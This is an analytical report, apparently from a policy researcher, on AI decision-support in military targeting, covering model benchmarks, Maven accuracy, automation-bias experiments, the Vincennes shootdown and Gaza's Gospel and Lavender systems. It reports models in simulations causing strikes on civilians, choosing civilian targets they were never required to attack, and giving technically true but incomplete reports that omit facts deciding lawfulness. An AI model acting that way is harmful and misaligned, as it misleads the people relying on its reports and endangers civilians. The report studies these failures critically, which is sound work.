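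Some individual boxes were plainly wrong. In frames released with the study, Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and 14 separate civilians in a single scene, NDTV reports, and several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. These examples show that such errors occur, but to plan around them, a staff would need to know how many of the civilians in view the model marked, how many fighters it missed, and how both figures changed with height, light and weather.

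In a third, narrower exercise, models looked at images from an observer drone and reported whether people were visible. Each positive report led to a simulated strike, and the model then saw the aftermath. GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and saw an aftermath image after 20 of its reports. Opus 5.5 objected and stopped, but only after its answers had led to simulated strikes on two small children and four adults who were civilians or surrendering soldiers.

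Vals AI rightly treats this as evidence about willingness, but the same evidence also shows how a report can be accurate but incomplete. A report that there is a human below can be true when the human is a child, yet it omits the fact that decides whether an attack would be lawful. The model gave no false answer, because nobody had asked whether the person was a fighter. A tester who checked those reports against the images could find them all correct.

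### Choosing targets in a simulated crisis

An older benchmark removes the problem of recognition. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had language models play states in an invented air conflict. Each simulation had six states, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. Each turn, a state could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five strikes were on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power stations, and five on targets classed as civilian, including a hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played 30 simulations, with ten set in each of the South China Sea, eastern Europe and the Middle East.

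The main measure, the civilian target rate, is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation. It was 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1 (about 104 strikes over 30 simulations) and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5 (27 strikes). The rules allowed at most 252 actions in a simulation (6 × 14 × 3), so even LLaMA-3.1 used about 1.4 per cent of its possible actions to attack civilian targets. But the menu named each target openly, and no model had to attack any of them. Drinkall reports that all three models violated the principle of distinction, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. If these are shares of simulations, they range from 5 to 20 out of 30.

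Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target a fixed casualty value, averaged from three historical attacks on similar places. A bridge scored 5, a railway station 30, a hospital 210 and a residential city 221. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Since each target's value was fixed, the rise means the models moved towards more harmful targets as the crisis went on. The values are rough and ignore the time of day, warnings and how many people live nearby. Drinkall intends them for comparing models, not for predicting deaths.

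This benchmark scores only the model's final judgement. The model sometimes ordered the strike even though the menu listed the target as a "civilian hospital", so better summaries would not correct that fault. A model that never chose the hospital might still leave the word "hospital" out of a summary, so a good score would not show that its summaries were safe.

The benchmark's legal categories are also cruder than the law's. It counts every strike on a commercial airport as a strike on a civilian target, although an airport that military aircraft use may be a lawful target. Playing a government in a crisis is also a different task from checking a target file for an officer.

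The three models were current in 2025 and companies have since replaced them, so the rates are out of date. The difference between the models is the more useful result. Given the same rules and scenarios, one model attacked civilian targets almost four times as often as another. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. If the Pentagon replaces the model behind a platform, the old model's having passed a test is little evidence that the new one would pass.

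### Maven's accuracy in 2024

The figures most often quoted for the Maven Smart System concern its image software. In 2024, Manson reported for Bloomberg, using figures the military had given her, that the software correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions such as snow.

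These numbers are more than two years old, and it is unclear whether "correctly" refers to completeness or accuracy. If the software found 60 of every 100 tanks in the images, the figure measures completeness, and the software missed the other 40. If 60 of every 100 boxes labelled "tank" contained a tank, the figure measures accuracy, and the other 40 boxes contained something else, perhaps a farmer's tractor. Missed tanks endanger the attacker's own troops. Civilians' safety depends mainly on the accuracy of the labels, because a false one endangers whoever is at that location.

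No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. The information the Pentagon has released since then mostly concerns speed. In a report to Congress, it credited its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office set up to reduce civilian harm, with a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage. The assistant reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, point out that nobody has independently verified this claim and that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. A check that once took 100 minutes and now takes three might be just as thorough, or much less so. To find out, someone would have to plant facts about civilians in the exercise data and count how many the staff found with and without the assistant.

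### Why one accuracy figure does not fit another theatre

Even a current and clearly defined figure would be hard to apply elsewhere. One reason is that the share of flags that are correct depends on how common military vehicles are. A hypothetical detector might flag 90 per cent of military lorries and, by mistake, 5 per cent of civilian ones. If those rates were the same at a desert depot, where half the lorries are military, and in a city, where 1 in 100 is, a flagged lorry would still be much more likely to be military at the depot.

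| | Desert depot | City |
|---|---|---|
| Lorries in view | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Military lorries | 500 | 10 |
| Military lorries flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Civilian lorries flagged | 25 | about 50 |
| Share of all lorries classified correctly | 92.5% | 95% |
| Share of flagged lorries that are military | 95% | 15% |

The detector is slightly more accurate in the city than at the depot, measured in the usual way as the share of all lorries classified correctly, but five out of six lorries it flags in the city are civilian. A commander who had learned at the depot to trust the flags would be badly misled in the city, even though the software is the same. The same caution applies to the error rate of about 10 per cent reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people as suspected militants.

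In practice the detector's own performance would also change. Software learns from examples and does worse on things they did not include, such as snow, a new camera angle or a local model of lorry. An enemy who knows what the software looks for can also disguise launchers as lorries, so what looks like a lorry in the image may be a launcher. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* uses Waymo's driverless cars as a comparison. They work after years of data collection and supervised testing, and even then only in limited, carefully mapped areas. Armed forces often fight where nobody has had years to collect data, and bombing changes the ground during the fighting.

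A language model that drops few facts when summarizing tidy reports in English may drop more from translated intercepts full of place names with several spellings. In a long war, the file on a building may repeat each important fact several times, but in the first days of a new war, a single report may contain the only sign of civilian use. Omitting the same share of facts from each report then does much more harm.

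Shoker and Dorsey argue that evaluations should test the model, data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of work together. A model that scores acceptably on a fixed set of questions may perform very differently when staff must process thousands of its outputs with only seconds for each. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that failures already seen in experiments with frontier models could plausibly lead a deployed system to misidentify civilian targets or underestimate collateral damage. Both arguments are predictions about military use, because few people outside the armed forces can observe it.

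### Why developers rarely test for the law of war

The companies that build the largest models run safety tests, but mostly for other dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies. The companies METR first studied, in 2024, all set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey write that the tests that decide whether a model is safe enough to sell, to consumers or to the government, do not cover international law or military decision support. In their account, legislation has tended to copy the companies' list of dangers. An Illinois bill, SB315, requires evaluations for "catastrophic risks", but frameworks of this type have historically left out decision-support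 systems.

The companies' terms of use help explain the gap. OpenAI prohibits using its public models to facilitate violence, and Anthropic bars using Claude to build targeting software. A developer with such a rule has more reason to test whether the model refuses and whether the company can catch violators than to test how well the model performs the prohibited task. Yet Drinkall lists Pentagon contracts from June and July 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for work that included planning and targeting.

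Some developers have begun to study targeting, but as a potential misuse of their models. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, has built evaluations of whether AI can carry out steps in the sequence that American officers follow in dynamic targeting. In a test for misuse, skill at locating targets is the cause for concern. A test for compliance with IHL would need to check whether a model that locates launchers well also overlooks the clinic across the road. The same model could do badly on both tests, and a developer that ran only the misuse test would not find out whether it overlooks clinics.

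Tests of whether models refuse unlawful orders also don't measure whether their summaries are complete. Drinkall describes one of the few published attempts to evaluate language models against IHL, in which Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. The responses are easy to score because the orders are unlawful on their face. But a model that always refused to help bomb a hospital could pass and still produce summaries that omit the fact that a building is a hospital.

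A fuller test is harder to write. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on the military advantage, the other weapons available and what the commander could have known, so testers often have no agreed answer to mark against. Realistic target files are secret, and a company without access to them has to invent its own. These obstacles matter much less when testing completeness. A tester can write a file of two hundred reports, put the flour queue in one of them and check whether the summary mentions it, without settling any question of law.

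The Pentagon has the files and could run such tests itself, but its capacity to do so has shrunk. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which is credited with the civilian layer for Maven, went from roughly 40 staff in January 2025 to nine at the end of that year, according to a department report cited by Shoker and Dorsey.

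## Automation bias and distrust of machine advice

Even if tests had established how often a system's summaries leave out an important fact, an officer reading one would still have to decide how far to trust it. People sometimes give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, which is called automation bias, and sometimes reject output that is reliable enough to follow, which is called algorithm aversion. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that over-reliance can persist even when other evidence contradicts the machine. For example, an officer might watch families queue at the warehouse and still accept the label "rocket store".

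### When trust is justified

Both definitions depend on how reliable the machine is, so one bad result cannot reveal either mistake. Suppose an analyst and a program each classify lorries as military or civilian. The analyst is right 70 per cent of the time, the program is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right:

- program right, analyst wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
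- analyst right, program wrong: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

The program is therefore right in 0.27/0.34, or about 79 per cent, of disagreements. An analyst who defers to it will be wrong in about one disagreement in five without being biased. If the program were right in only 60 per cent of all cases, it would be right in 39 per cent of disagreements, and the same deference would be automation bias.

This calculation needs accuracy figures for both the software and the staff, and the public figures for Maven date from 2024. People who disagree about whether officers trust the platform too much or the right amount therefore lack the figures that would settle the question.

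A justified belief can also be a poor reason to stop checking. In the invented list of 1,000 targets, 980 of the 982 unmarked sites were still military, so an officer would be correct to conclude that an unmarked site was very probably military. But the officer would be relying too heavily on the output if they took the missing mark as proof that somebody had examined the site.

### Acting on wrong output and failing to act

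One of the two forms of automation bias is acting on wrong output, which psychologists call an error of commission. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot, an American air-defence missile. Faults in its automatic tracking and friend-or-foe identification contributed to three deaths, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

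The other form of automation bias is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Psychologists call this an error of omission, which is confusing here because the term refers to the person's failure to act, not to information missing from the summary.

Failing to act is the greater danger for readers of summaries. When a summary omits a fact, the officer has no doubtful line to check, and may assume there are no civilians because the summary mentions none. If the officer does nothing, a planned attack goes ahead unless somebody else stops it.

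People may also guard less against this mistake. Research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. An officer might therefore worry more about ordering a wrong strike than about leaving a file unopened, even though failing to read the file can lead to a wrong strike.

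### Why people trust machines too much or too little

Workload and time pressure are the best-studied causes of automation bias. Accepting a machine's answer saves effort, which matters more when a person has many files to review. Disputed reports of very short approval times in Gaza have made rushed approval the most familiar worry about military systems.

People can also become careless when automation performs well. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This may be because people get almost no practice in catching failures when failures are rare. In the invented target list, about 1 in 490 unmarked sites was wrong, so an officer approving ten a day would meet a wrong one about every 49 days, and would learn of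 it only if somebody traced the mistake afterwards.

When several people share responsibility for a target, each may accept a summary unchecked because they assume that another has read the source reports. This explanation is plausible, but experiments in which people work alone cannot test it. Orders can also lead an unbiased operator to accept a summary without checking it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior officers set procedures telling staff to accept the output, the fault lies with those officers. They suggest studying such cases with teams in a laboratory.

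People often start to distrust a system after seeing it fail. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which this happened even when the system was normally very reliable. People who are sure of their own ability can also reject sound advice, while those who are unsure tend to accept advice whether it is good or bad. In one study Horowitz and Kahn cite, people often blamed themselves for a machine's poor advice and so kept relying on it.

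### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested some of these ideas in 2022 on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They received a guide with instructions to compare the wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape.

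After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each participant played ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and the last five were harder. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep the original answer or change it. The adviser was either an algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that testing and training were still going on. The advice was either right or wrong. These three variations made eight conditions, and in a ninth the participant got no advice and could not change the answer.

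Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They followed a well-tested human slightly more often than a well-tested algorithm, but among advisers still in training they preferred the algorithm. In the harder rounds, they changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often with an algorithm and 4 points more often with a human.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. Their model predicted that people with the lowest scores would change their answer on an algorithm's advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the highest scores. They interpreted this as aversion to algorithms among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgement among those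 who know a lot.

The measure does not fully support that reading, because it also counts switches that corrected a mistake. The curve shows how readily people took an algorithm's advice, not how often they were wrong to take it. It is also least certain at high index scores, because about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32 on an index that runs to 1. A separate result is better evidence about judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose with AI background, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

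Another doubt comes from the practice scores, which averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would have given 2.5. Many participants therefore cannot have been using the guide successfully, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to follow an adviser described as having extensive training. The advice was wrong about half the time however the instructions described the adviser, so participants who believed the description gave the advice too much weight, but the instructions had given them a reason to.

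### West Point cadets compared with civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets taking a compulsory course to participate for a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 gave complete responses. They compared these cadets with the 702 civilians in the 2022 data who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

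They had reasons to expect either result. Officers under pressure to decide quickly might rely on software, especially if they knew little about how it works. But cadets study military technology and decision-making and expect to use such tools in combat. The cadets did follow wrong advice less often.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer, as a share of all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
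| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with any AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of easier rounds with any AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper's headline figures of 9.0 per cent for civilians and 3.9 per cent for cadets understate how often wrong advice led people into error. They come from 143 switches in 1,592 rounds and 20 in 516. Those round totals are about as large as the number of easier rounds in which an algorithm gave any advice, right or wrong, so about half had no wrong advice to follow. Halving the totals gives about 18 per cent for civilians and 8 per cent for cadets, which agrees with the model estimates. The cadets' estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.4 to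 12.1 per cent.

The paper also gives two sets of switching rates. In its tables, civilians switched in 23 per cent of all rounds with advice and cadets in 14 per cent. Its text gives 11.6 and 6.5 per cent without explaining the difference. For civilians, the text's rates for algorithms and for human analysts (12.1 and 11.1 per cent) add up to the 23 per cent in the table. The most likely explanation is that the researchers divided the switches for each type of adviser by the rounds for both types, though the cadets' figures fit this less exactly. In both sets, cadets switched a little more than half as often as civilians.

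Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that aversion was much more common than bias, and that cadets were no better than civilians at avoiding aversion. The figures do not support these conclusions, because they appear to count as aversion every case in which the advice was right and the participant did not switch. A cadet who called an aircraft friendly, was told that it was friendly and kept that answer would count as averse. If the cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, about 200 of their 229 supposed rejections of advice were of this kind. The experiment may contain good evidence on aversion, but only among participants whose first answer was wrong.

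The finding on bias is more robust, though its cause is unclear. The gap between cadets and civilians remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. None of those factors predicted who would follow wrong advice, which fits poorly with the earlier theory that knowing more about AI protects people. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps but accept that they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways, since the academy had selected the cadets and many of the civilians were not American.

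Another problem is that the samples were taken three years apart, and chatbots came into wide use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that comparing wings and tails does not depend on the year, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is fair for ability, but willingness to take a machine's advice could have risen or fallen. A new civilian sample in 2025 would have settled whether it had.

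Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public could stand in for military personnel, since fairly junior staff identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect a difference. The cadets then behaved differently from the public, so it would be rash to assume that a colonel with 20 years' service, or a sergeant who labels drone images every day, behaves like a cadet.

It is also uncertain how much of this behaviour is specific to machine advice. The cadets switched about as often on a human's advice as on an algorithm's. The adviser's description made more difference, and cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser could be sensible in real use, provided the description is true. If an armed force tells its officers that a summarising tool has passed extensive tests, they will probably trust it more, but no current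 public test shows that such tools reliably include the facts needed to protect civilians.

### How reading a summary differs

Participants in both studies could see the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues measured bias only in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not be sure of the answer however carefully they looked. An officer who reads a summary without the source reports is closer to the situation in the harder rounds. The West Point results come from people who could have caught the mistake, so they may understate how often people follow wrong advice when they cannot catch it.

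Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and were reminded of it when the advice appeared, whereas someone who opens a summary of an unfamiliar building has no earlier judgement to defend. The summary forms their first impression, which any later report has to overcome.

The experiments also did not test for failures to act, a limit Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. When participants received no advice, the round ended, so they had no chance to notice that something was missing and respond to it. The experiments therefore provide no data on the form of bias that matters most for summaries.

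There is little research on military users. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, though its participants were students. Other studies they cite asked military samples about their attitudes and found that some trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how forces should use and oversee it. These stated attitudes are weak evidence of how people behave when they have a full queue and a deadline.

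The closest evidence on people who read AI-written text comes from medicine. The physicians mentioned earlier missed most of the errors in AI-drafted messages even though they were working in their own field, so expertise alone may not stop an intelligence officer from missing errors in an AI summary.

Researchers could run a more direct experiment by giving serving analysts files on invented buildings, in which the source reports contain a sign of civilian use that the summary omits. Some analysts would get only the summary, while others could also open the reports. The researchers would tell half of each group that a colleague wrote the summary and the other half that software wrote it. Counting who approved the attack, who opened the reports and who asked for another look would show how much analysts rely on a summary, and whether they rely on it more when they think software wrote it.

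### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard (Los Angeles Times, *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*). Kahn and colleagues use the shootdown as their example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

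The official inquiry does not support this. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. That remained a matter for human judgement. Aegis correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, where the missile hit it. Several crew members remembered it descending, and some recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet.

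The mistake began when the crew accepted a transponder reading. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. An operator queried its transponder, saw a code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced a possible F-14. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the device set to the airfield area while the airliner flew on. Another crew member then labelled the contact "F-14" on the large display. The ship's main system recorded only the airliner's own code, which was different.

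From then on, people passed the conclusion to one another. A petty officer called out that the aircraft was losing height, although his screen must have shown it climbing. The senior air-defence officer repeated this to the captain without checking the read-out on his own console. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than a minute for the final decision. One officer had stood up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain had raised a hand to acknowledge him.

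A medical team that studied the crew suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress expect a certain course of events and reject whatever does not fit it. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crowe thought they probably did not settle the decision, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

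The case is a much better example of the danger of relying on a summary than of aversion in the strict sense. The captain had a short spoken account from a trusted subordinate, while the data that contradicted it was available on a nearby screen. People had produced that account, so the danger does not depend on AI. The case is a poor example of aversion because nobody weighed the altitude reading and decided that the machine was unreliable. The key people did not look at the reading, and they had trusted a different device when it gave a misleading code.

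True aversion could also harm civilians. If software flagged the families at the warehouse, an officer might dismiss the correct warning because earlier ones had been false alarms.

### What has reduced the bias

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs made users think critically about an algorithm's output and verify it independently. Explanations were less dependable, and simplistic or hard-to-follow ones could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. An explanation of why the software labelled a building a rocket store could therefore make the label more persuasive without making it easier to check.

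Tracing each line of a summary to its source does not reveal what the summary omits. To find omissions, an officer would need a prompt to look beyond the summary, such as an instruction to search the reports for signs of civilian use. Officers could also follow the order of the aircraft experiments and write down, before reading the summary, which facts would rule out an attack, then compare the summary with that list. Both ideas follow from the research, but the aircraft identification studies tested neither.

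People often place more confidence in training than the evidence supports. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and air-defence units to argue that training, design and organisational processes can all reduce the bias. Case studies can show how an accident happened, but they can't measure how many errors a course would prevent. The West Point comparison is consistent with the view that training helps, but the people compared were not randomly assigned to attend the academy. A fairer test would give a randomly chosen half of a group of officers a course on a particular tool's failures and then have the whole group use the tool.

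The large displays on the *Vincennes* could not show altitude in real time, so the captain's team had to check smaller screens. After the accident, Crowe recommended finding a way to show on the large displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, as the Los Angeles Times reported. An equivalent change to a targeting platform would show the date of the last report of civilian activity, or state that there is no such report, beside the label on the map.

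Any trial of measures against automation bias should count how often officers ignore correct warnings as well as how often they follow wrong advice. Training officers to doubt everything on the screen would reduce automation bias, but it would also teach them to dismiss the software when it correctly warned that families were at the door.

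## Human review when targets come in large numbers

An officer who has learned when to doubt a machine also needs the means to act on that doubt. Approving an attack can take only a click on a screen, and the log entry is the same whether the officer spent an hour on the file or never opened it. A record of approval therefore doesn't show that the officer reviewed the file, although armed forces often respond to concerns about targeting software by saying that a person approves every attack.

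### What a reviewer must be able to do

A review is meaningful if the reviewer can see the source reports, has time to read those that matter, understands where the system tends to go wrong, and can refuse the target without suffering for it. Someone with authority can formally approve a target even when none of these conditions is met.

In the warehouse example, only one line in two hundred reports mentions families queueing for flour. Suppose a captain has an hour to review the target but is given only the one-page summary, which she can read in two minutes. The extra time may help her notice that the newest date on the page is in February and lead her to refuse to approve the attack until someone takes another look. But she can't learn about the families by rereading the page, because it doesn't mention them.

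A major has all two hundred reports but only 20 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed, he can read about 80 words, which is a few lines of the summary or part of one report. He will probably read the summary, so having the reports makes no practical difference. Both officers have approved a summary without carrying out a meaningful review.

Commanders rarely read source reports themselves, and the definition doesn't require them to. An analyst can read the reports instead, as long as any doubts reach the person who can stop the attack. Review fails if the commander hasn't read the reports and the analyst who has read them cannot object.

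### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, is the main publicly known example of people reviewing large numbers of targets. Most of the detail comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously.

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to attack. *A mass assassination factory*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, described the system based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli military chief of staff, had said in an interview that the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. A source from the unit that ran the system said that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt that their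 superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. Judging analysts by that number gives them a reason not to reject any targets.

According to +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), which draws on accounts from six intelligence officers, the Lavender software marks people as potential targets. It learns what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have in common and looks for the same traits among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A book by the commander of the intelligence unit behind it gives examples of such traits, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Lavender gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100, and officers set the threshold above which someone becomes a potential target. The list grew and shrank as they moved the threshold, and at its peak it held about 37,000 names.

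The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender 90 per cent accurate. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer called B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. Because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, he checked only that the target was a man, which he could usually tell from a voice.

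That check would catch a woman the software had marked, but not a civilian man. B. described a common error that the check would miss, in which a Hamas member gave his phone to a son or brother and the software mistook that relative for the member.

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 mistakes. This is a rough estimate because the sample reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also employs civilians, so the share of non-fighters could have been higher. When officers lowered the threshold, the software began to mark police and civil defence workers, and the error rate probably rose. A sample also cannot replace a review of each name, because it estimates how many names are wrong without identifying them.

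Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Sources said it accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders. In The Guardian's *The machine did it coldly* (2024), one source recalled that the limit changed over time and was once five. With a fixed limit, an officer can compare the estimated civilian deaths with a number instead of deciding whether this militant's death justifies the harm to this family.

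### The denial and the later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this account. It said it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike.

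Most of the statement describes rules. An army can require an independent examination while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it, so the statement and B.'s account could both be true. *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), a commentary on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, likewise finds the two sides "at least partially consonant". It asks what happens after the machine's initial assessment, and whether analysts vet a target before it goes to the team that handles the strike.

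The claim that no system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with other evidence. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of the intelligence unit's data science centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions.

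The fullest later account is *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation based on documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. In the NZ Herald's reprint, vetting a target from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Even the shortest of these times is nine times as long as B.'s, which qualifies the claim that review took seconds. But the investigation also supports parts of his account. Two people said that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people with no confirmation at all, and another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

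Dwoskin's sources also said that analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but that reports for senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from software or from a human source. Without that information, a commander cannot allow for the software's known weaknesses. An internal audit had found, for instance, that some of the Arabic-language tools misunderstood slang.

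The estimates of civilian harm could leave out just as much. For a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, the soldier said, analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast and divided that number by the district's usual population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the screen showed green for the building and the target could go to a commander. If 10,000 people normally live in a district and the mast detects 2,400 phones, the result is 24 per cent, which is green. But if each phone's owner has one child there without a phone, the true figure is 48 per cent. A district average also cannot show that one building is full while its neighbours are empty. The soldier thought that calling residents would have been more accurate, but much slower.

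Israel's military has said publicly that it uses the Gospel to produce targets quickly, and that it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. There is strong evidence that review of some low-ranking suspects became cursory early on, because two investigations describe it in similar terms, although their anonymous sources may overlap. The Guardian's article relied on the same six officers as +972 Magazine, so it is not a third confirmation. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, also attributes its figure of 37,000 to +972 Magazine.

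The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own work. Nobody has established how many approvals were that quick, or how many people died because the software marked them wrongly. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless Israel opens its systems to them.

### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

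Total review time grows in proportion to the number of targets. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours. To finish within a day, seven people would have to work 24 hours without a break. The table gives the same calculation for other review times and for staff who work eight-hour shifts.

| Time per target | Total hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers working 24 hours without a break | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
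|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 42 | 125 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | 209 | 625 |

A large headquarters could find the 21 reviewers needed to spend ten minutes on each target, and perhaps the 125 needed to spend an hour. But if a target has two hundred reports, ten minutes allows three seconds for each report and an hour allows 18. Even an hour is enough only if the reviewer can quickly find the few reports that matter, and the search may miss some of them. If two people must check each target independently, every figure in the table doubles.

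The Gaza figures allow a rough test of whether thin review was unavoidable. Striking 15,000 targets in 35 days means about 429 a day. Reviewing each for one hour would have required 54 people working eight-hour shifts, and five hours each would have required 268. Dwoskin's sources said the target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. Not all of them could vet targets, and they must also have examined candidates that the air force never struck, but many of the targets came from files that analysts had compiled before the war. The comparison is too crude to show how long each review could have lasted, but a shortage of people alone probably doesn't explain checks of a few seconds.

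One of +972 Magazine's sources gave a different reason for the brief reviews. He said that a senior commander was worth an officer's time but a junior militant was not, and that the army accepted the resulting mistakes. On this account, a civilian whom the software had wrongly marked as a junior militant got the least scrutiny, even though closer review could have revealed the error.

### Targets reviewed long before the strike

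Dividing the day's staff hours by the day's strikes can be unfair to the people who plan attacks, because it omits earlier work on the targets. Most deliberate targets go through vetting, validation and legal advice weeks or years before anyone attacks them. An officer who spends two minutes on such a target on the day of the strike may only be confirming that nothing has changed. According to Dwoskin, before the war Israeli analysts had to confirm each entry in the target bank with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it.

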